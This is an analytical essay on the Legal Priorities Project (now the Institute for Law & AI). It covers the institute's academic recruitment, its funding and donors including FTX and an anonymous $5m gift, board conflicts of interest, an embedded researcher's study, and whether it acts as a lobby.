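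Plenty of academics were willing to consider working for LPP when it searched for senior researchers in 2022. The 79 applicants included 3 full professors, 7 associate professors and 28 assistant professors or lecturers. But the only one LPP hired, Maas, had been one of its summer fellows the year before. Another 59 researchers sent expressions of interest, and none got an offer.

This could mean that law schools had produced almost nobody suitable, or that LPP was too strict in wanting senior people who already knew a subject that barely existed in law schools. An experienced professor of administrative law could probably have learned the basics of existential risk in a few months.

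Two of the four founders, Winter and Martínez, now have university posts. Winter taught "Law & Effective Altruism" at ITAM, but his Cambridge title is in law and AI. This fits a wider pattern, in which universities have been much more willing to accept work on AI than work on longtermism.

Eight of the twelve research affiliates listed in the institute's 2025 annual report worked at law schools, from Alabama to Jerusalem. The institute was only partly responsible for their interest in the field. Four of the eight (Arbel, Frazier, Kolt and Sharma) helped write the 2024 agenda for AI safety law, which came out of a Center for AI Safety workshop. That workshop may have done as much to bring professors into the field as any of LPP's own events.

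Student-edited law reviews have been quite receptive. The *Fordham Law Review* accepted O'Keefe and colleagues' article, the *Washington University Law Review* accepted Kolt's, and the *Wisconsin Law Review* accepted "Unbundling AI Openness" for 2026. In that article, Parth Nobel, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma argue that an AI system has many parts and that the law could treat the openness of each one separately. These articles show that a scholar can publish on advanced AI without damaging an academic career. But professors, not the students who select articles, decide whom to hire and what to teach.

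Law schools have quickly added teaching on AI, but mostly on how lawyers should use it. Case Western Reserve requires its law students to earn a certificate in legal AI, and the National Law Review reports that schools including Suffolk and Quinnipiac have introduced AI courses or requirements. WashU Law taught "AI & the Practice of Law" to 29 aspiring law students in summer 2026 and will now offer the course four times a year. Students might complete such courses without discussing what the law should do about a dangerous model.

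A few programmes come closer. UC Law San Francisco's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* (2026) describes training in AI policy and practice for students and practising lawyers. Robin Feldman, who directs the school's AI Law and Innovation Institute, gave a keynote on the promise and risks of AI. The Center for Law & AI Risk comes closer still, but it isn't a department that hires faculty.

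LawAI now plans to train law professors itself. Its *Law & AI Academic Fellowship* offers $130,000 a year for two years to people who want a career in American legal academia. It is meant as an alternative to the temporary law school posts that usually prepare future professors. Fellows will spend most of their time writing articles and don't have to teach. They will have an academic mentor and do practice interviews before they apply for jobs. The research interests include AI and tax law, labour law and biosecurity, so fellows could join many parts of a law faculty.

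Applications closed on 31 July 2026, and the first fellows may not look for permanent jobs until 2028. Their success will be easier to judge than that of the summer programmes, because a law school that hires one of them permanently will be spending its own money.

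## Who pays for this work, and to whom do its lawyers answer?

Donors pay for nearly all of the institute's work, and its largest known gift came through an intermediary that doesn't reveal who gave the money. The future people LPP set out to protect can't check what lawyers do on their behalf, so only the funders, a small board and readers of the published work can.

### Where the money came from

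The institute's legal name is still Legal Priorities Inc. *Legal Priorities Inc*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of tax filings, gives its finances up to 2024. The last column of this table comes from lists of grants, so a payment may belong to the year before or after the one shown.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Funders with known amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
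| 2020 | $156,000 | $50,000 | $106,000 | None |
| 2021 | $750,000 | $439,000 | $414,000 | Jaan Tallinn $265,000; Long-Term Future Fund $135,000 |
| 2022 | $1,459,000 | $1,145,000 | $728,000 | FTX Future Fund, nearly $1.2m; Tallinn $115,000 |
| 2023 | $963,000 | $1,117,000 | $226,000 | Tallinn $103,000; Open Philanthropy $34,000 |
| 2024 | $7,853,000 | $2,055,000 | $6,023,000 | National Philanthropic Trust $4,975,000; Vanguard Charitable $245,000; Open Philanthropy $75,000; Future of Life Institute $15,000 |

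Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses applications for wealthy donors and publishes the results. Its list shows three grants to LPP, totaling $483,000, and none to the institute in the 2024 to 2026 rounds.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021) describes the $135,000 as money for hiring staff to do "longtermist academic legal research". That grant and Tallinn's first together made up just over half of LPP's income in 2021. The two funders weren't fully separate, because Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 in the same round as his first grant to LPP.

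LPP reported that it had applied for 14 grants by the end of 2022. Funders had approved ten in full and three in part, and one was pending. The applications may have been good, but LPP was also mostly asking large grantmakers in effective altruism, who already shared its aims. Its staff wanted to avoid depending on one or a few donors, but admitted that this was hard for anyone working on a neglected subject.

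Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made one grant of $170,000 for general support while LPP was still working on biological risk as well as AI. According to Open Philanthropy, the $34,000 in the table paid for research on lawsuits in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety. The $75,000 was for the summer fellowship in law and AI.

### What happened to the FTX money?

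The EA Forum entry on the institute states that by July 2022 LPP had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaker that FTX's founder financed. If LPP counted all of it as 2022 income, the money made up about four-fifths of its income that year.

FTX went bankrupt that November. The people managing the bankruptcy later recovered about $70 million from more than fifty nonprofits without going to court. In its public report for 2022, LPP discusses how the collapse changed attitudes to longtermism, but doesn't mention its own Future Fund grants or whether it had to return any of the money.

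LPP's tax data show that it spent about $153,000 more than it received in 2023, yet its net assets fell by $502,000. The deficit leaves about $348,000 of that fall unexplained. A repayment to FTX's creditors or a promised grant that never arrived could explain the difference, but so could an ordinary correction to the previous year's accounts.

LPP was in a weak financial position when it changed its name. At the end of 2023, its net assets would have covered about ten weeks of spending. A year later, its net assets were 27 times as large.

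### The five-million-dollar gift

Most of that recovery came from the National Philanthropic Trust. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $4,974,689 from the trust in 2024, about 65% of LawAI's contributions that year if all of it arrived then.

The trust mainly manages donor-advised funds. A donor gives it money, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The filing names the trust, not the donor. Vanguard Charitable works the same way. In Grantable's list for 2024, only $90,000 came from foundations that gave under their own names, about 1% of the year's contributions. About $2.4 million doesn't appear in the list.

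The $34,000 from Open Philanthropy also seems to have reached LPP through the trust, since Grantable lists exactly that sum in 2023. This shows how a known funder can appear under another name, but the sum is far too small to identify who gave the five million.

Anonymous giving is legal and common, and the donor may have had an innocent reason, such as avoiding requests from other charities. LawAI presumably knows who the donor is, but outsiders can't check whether the donor has money in an AI company or wants a particular law passed, so they can't tell whether there is a conflict of interest.

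The gift paid for growth, but it can't have prompted LPP's decision to concentrate on AI, which came earlier. LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, and at that rate the reserves it held at the start of the year would have lasted about 14 months. An organisation of that size has to find another large gift fairly soon, which gives its biggest donors some influence even if they never ask for anything.

LawAI also earned $93,000 from services in 2023 and $151,000 in 2024, when they brought in 2% of its total income. In its latest annual report, LawAI lists consulting for governments, academia and industry among its main activities and says that Winter advised the European AI Office on the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. If a company covered by the Code were also a client, readers of the institute's work on EU law would want to know. Nothing in the filings suggests that this has happened,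 but the summaries don't name clients.

### The board

O'Keefe and Jade Leung held two of the five seats on LPP's board in 2022 while working at OpenAI. LPP was then preparing research on what the law already required of companies developing large language models, and OpenAI was the most prominent of those companies.

O'Keefe and Leung had two of the board's five votes, too few to carry a decision, and neither took any pay from LPP. There is no record of OpenAI giving LPP money or telling it what to write. But a board also chooses priorities and judges the director's work, and two people with jobs and perhaps shares at a leading AI company had an obvious interest in both. The staff thanked them for reviewing parts of the annual report in which LPP announced that it would do more on AI, though they may have been chosen because they knew the subject best.

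Both left the board in September 2023, according to ProPublica. O'Keefe later joined the staff, so that conflict has ended. Robert Trager joined the board in April 2024.

The present board has a different weakness because three of its four members founded the organisation, which also paid two of the four in 2024. Winter received $192,500 as president and Martínez $15,390 as treasurer. Small nonprofits often have boards like this, and founders usually care a great deal about the quality of the work. But they are less likely than outsiders to conclude that the organisation has outlived its purpose or needs a new director.

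Charity Navigator's *Legal Priorities Inc* gives LawAI full marks for having a committee to oversee audits and for reporting no loans to its officers. These checks help catch misuse of money, but they don't show whether funders or clients affect the research. LawAI calls itself independent, but it doesn't appear to publish rules on which money it will refuse or when an author must disclose an interest.

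ProPublica also notes that the 2020 filing reported a conflict-of-interest transaction. Nonprofits must report certain dealings with their own directors and officers, and reporting one isn't an admission of wrongdoing. ProPublica's summary gives no details, but the sum was probably small, since LPP spent only about $50,000 that year.

### A scholar inside the project

John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, has given the fullest account of how these lawyers make decisions. He spent five months inside LPP, observed 59 meetings and interviewed 53 people in the wider movement. His university paid for the study, and its ethics board approved it.

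In 2022 Bliss joined LPP, which he had been studying, for a year's residency as a senior research fellow. He gave talks that LPP listed among its achievements. LPP also listed "Existential Advocacy," his study of the organization, among its own academic papers.

A researcher who sits through dozens of LPP's meetings can see whether its staff use the methods they describe, which a questionnaire would not show. But he may also come to like his subjects and share their assumptions. Bliss is open about the access LPP gave him. His claim that the movement has already helped to establish new legal mechanisms is less reliable than his descriptions of how people worked, and it needs evidence from outside the movement.

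He found a "priorities methodology", a formal way of choosing goals and then strategies, with steps meant to reduce cognitive bias. Public interest lawyers usually start with a client's problem instead. Tenants with a bad landlord, for example, go to a lawyer, who works out with them whether to sue, negotiate or talk to a newspaper. Existential advocates have no such clients, so they start from the danger they have ranked highest.

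Bliss treats this as an innovation. Advocates of formal comparison worry that people neglect dangers that seem remote or have no victims yet, and comparing risks formally makes those dangers harder to ignore. It does less to correct biases that all the participants share. If ten people with similar values, friends and funders compare their estimates, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

Bliss also identifies four norms in the movement's culture, which he calls uncertainty, deliberative rationality, supportive dissent, and epistemic identity. Roughly, these mean that people should admit how unsure they are, decide by argument, disagree without hostility, and see careful thinking as part of who they are.

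In the mistakes section of LPP's annual report, staff wrote that they had hired two part-time employees and soon let them go. They also admitted that discussions of LPP's theory of change, its account of how its work would lead to results, had gone on for months and sometimes left colleagues unsure how their own goals fitted in. Few organisations volunteer this kind of information, though it also shows that deliberation can take up a lot of a small team's time.

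But LPP also offered major donors and close collaborators a private version of the report with "additional confidential updates". There can be good reasons for that, such as protecting a delicate conversation with an official. Still, LPP gave its major donors a fuller account of itself than it gave the people it hoped to protect, including those alive today.

Bliss thinks the method runs into difficulty when advocates try to mobilise a broader movement of lawyers. A small group can agree on a ranking of what matters and act on it, but a thousand lawyers will bring their own clients and convictions, and many won't accept someone else's ranking. He recommends ways to adapt the method as the movement grows and takes on more direct and prominent legal work.

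That growth has happened. In early 2023 LPP planned to join policy efforts only if others had already begun them, the risks were low and the possible benefits were high. Two years later its director was advising a regulator and testifying before the European Parliament. Mistakes now matter more, so the institute needs more outside criticism than it did when it mainly produced working papers.

### Speaking for people who can't object

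One of Bliss's interviewees said that future generations "don't get to chime in because: no time travel". Lawyers already represent some clients who can't instruct them. In a custody case, for example, a court can appoint a guardian to speak for a baby, hear complaints about the guardian, and replace one who does the job badly. But nobody appointed LPP's lawyers to represent future generations, and no judge can dismiss them on those generations' behalf.

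Lawyers can stray from their clients' wishes even when those clients are alive. In 1976 the legal scholar Derrick Bell argued that civil rights lawyers had kept pressing for racially balanced schools when many of the Black parents they represented mainly wanted better ones. Those parents could tell their lawyers so, but if existential advocates misjudge what future people need, those people won't be able to complain until it is too late to help.

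The advocates' best reply is to claim very little about what future people want. Nearly everyone alive in two hundred years will be glad that humanity survived, and will prefer clean air and working institutions to ruins. A lawyer who argues for safer virus laboratories can rely on these preferences without guessing at anyone's politics. People alive today want the same things, so the lawyer can also answer to them.

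This reply gets weaker as the proposals get more specific. Future people would presumably want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they wouldn't necessarily want a federal licensing agency instead of state laws, or a high compute threshold instead of a low one. On questions like these, a lawyer who claims to speak for future people is giving her own opinion and should defend it as such.

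LawAI mostly makes arguments that opponents can check. Its papers on preemption and the definition of a frontier model, for example, rely on statutes, cases and practical effects. LawAI no longer presents itself as an advocate for future generations, so the charge of speaking for them without permission applies much more to LPP than to the present institute.

### Does the far future crowd out the present?

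Bliss notes that critics accuse the movement of drawing attention away from present injustice. A tenant facing eviction or a worker wrongly rejected by an algorithm needs a lawyer now, and a talented graduate who spends her career trying to prevent human extinction does not help either of them.

One advocate told Bliss that preventing existential risk was "the most inclusive movement, because it's trying to preserve everything". That's a poor answer to the tenant, who benefits if humanity survives, as everyone does, but can still be evicted. A better answer is that extinction would also kill people alive today, which puts present people on both sides of the comparison.

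It is unclear how much money and talent the movement has diverted from other legal work. LPP was small, and its main donors were looking for ways to reduce extinction risk. Without LPP, they would more likely have funded another AI safety group than housing lawyers. The loss of young lawyers could be larger, since some of the thousands who now apply for LawAI's fellowships might otherwise have gone into civil rights or legal aid. But others would have gone to corporate firms, and nobody has counted either group.

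The long-term argument still appears in fundraising. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, a page inviting donations to the institute, describes AI's risks as potentially disruptive enough to alter the course of human civilisation. The wording is Founders Pledge's own, and it suggests that some of the institute's donors may still be paying for the old mission, even though its lawyers now write about audits and trade secrets.

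### One donor, many organisations

A donor doesn't have to tell a scholar what to write in order to shape a field. It is enough to choose which scholars get two free years to write. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list shows how far one person's money reaches among the people and groups around LawAI:

| Recipient | Connection | Grant from Tallinn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety | Hosted the 2023 workshop behind the agenda for AI safety law | $909,000 (late 2023) |
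| Center for Law & AI Risk | Salib and Arbel run it | $134,000 (2024) |
| ILINA Program | A former LPP fellow founded it | $369,000 (2025) |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Trager directs it | $311,000 (2025) |
| GovAI | Employs Freund | $552,000 (2026) |

The same donor has helped to fund some of these groups, so their support for LPP's view that AI risk deserves legal research is less independent than it seems. Two of LawAI's four directors also work for organisations he supports.

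Other large donors have similar interests. Open Philanthropy gave $846,265 to the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which also recruits academics and lawyers into AI law, about three times the total of its three listed grants to LPP. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began listing grants from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has long paid for most of Open Philanthropy's work. He and Tallinn together gave $840,000 to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, before any matching funds.

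In the donors' defence, law schools weren't hiring people to study AI catastrophes in 2020 and governments weren't funding them, so someone else had to pay first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a changing group of independent assessors, who may back projects outside its donors' priorities. It also publishes its grant amounts, so anyone can compile a table like this one. Businesses also funded Henry Manne's economics course for judges, and that didn't make the economics he taught false.

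The comparison should still worry a careful donor, because Manne's course worked. If the donors who support AI law are wrong about which risks matter, few people in the field will have the time and money to show it.

### Is it a lobby?

Opponents of AI regulation go further and call such groups a coordinated lobby. In 2023 Politico described a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers in Washington, in a story about congressional fellows paid with Open Philanthropy money. That fellowship was not LawAI's, but the description could easily extend to an institute with similar funders and a Washington office.

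Parts of the description are accurate. The groups share donors, their staff move between them, and some of LawAI's alumni work for regulators. LPP wrote in its 2022 report that it would coordinate with others before engaging in policy work, because of the "unilateralist's curse". If ten groups are each considering whether to promote a risky bill, nine may hold back because they think it would backfire, but if the tenth is more optimistic and goes ahead, all ten live with the result. Talking first is a sensible precaution, though a senator on the other side might reasonably call it coordination.

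The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that someone directs what these lawyers say. Frazier, a LawAI research affiliate, backed the moratorium on state AI laws, Bullock criticised the Great American AI Act, and Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree in print about liability. A lobby with a single message would have stopped at least some of these statements.

American charities may lobby only to a limited extent, but the rules generally don't count nonpartisan analysis, or technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing, as lobbying. Much of what LawAI publishes looks like nonpartisan analysis. A paper that urges Congress to change one clause of a particular bill is closer to lobbying, even if its legal reasoning is excellent.

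LawAI could answer many of these suspicions by naming its largest donors and consulting clients, as some think tanks do. It might lose a donor who values privacy, but a legislator who received its advice could then find out who had paid for it before deciding how much to trust it.
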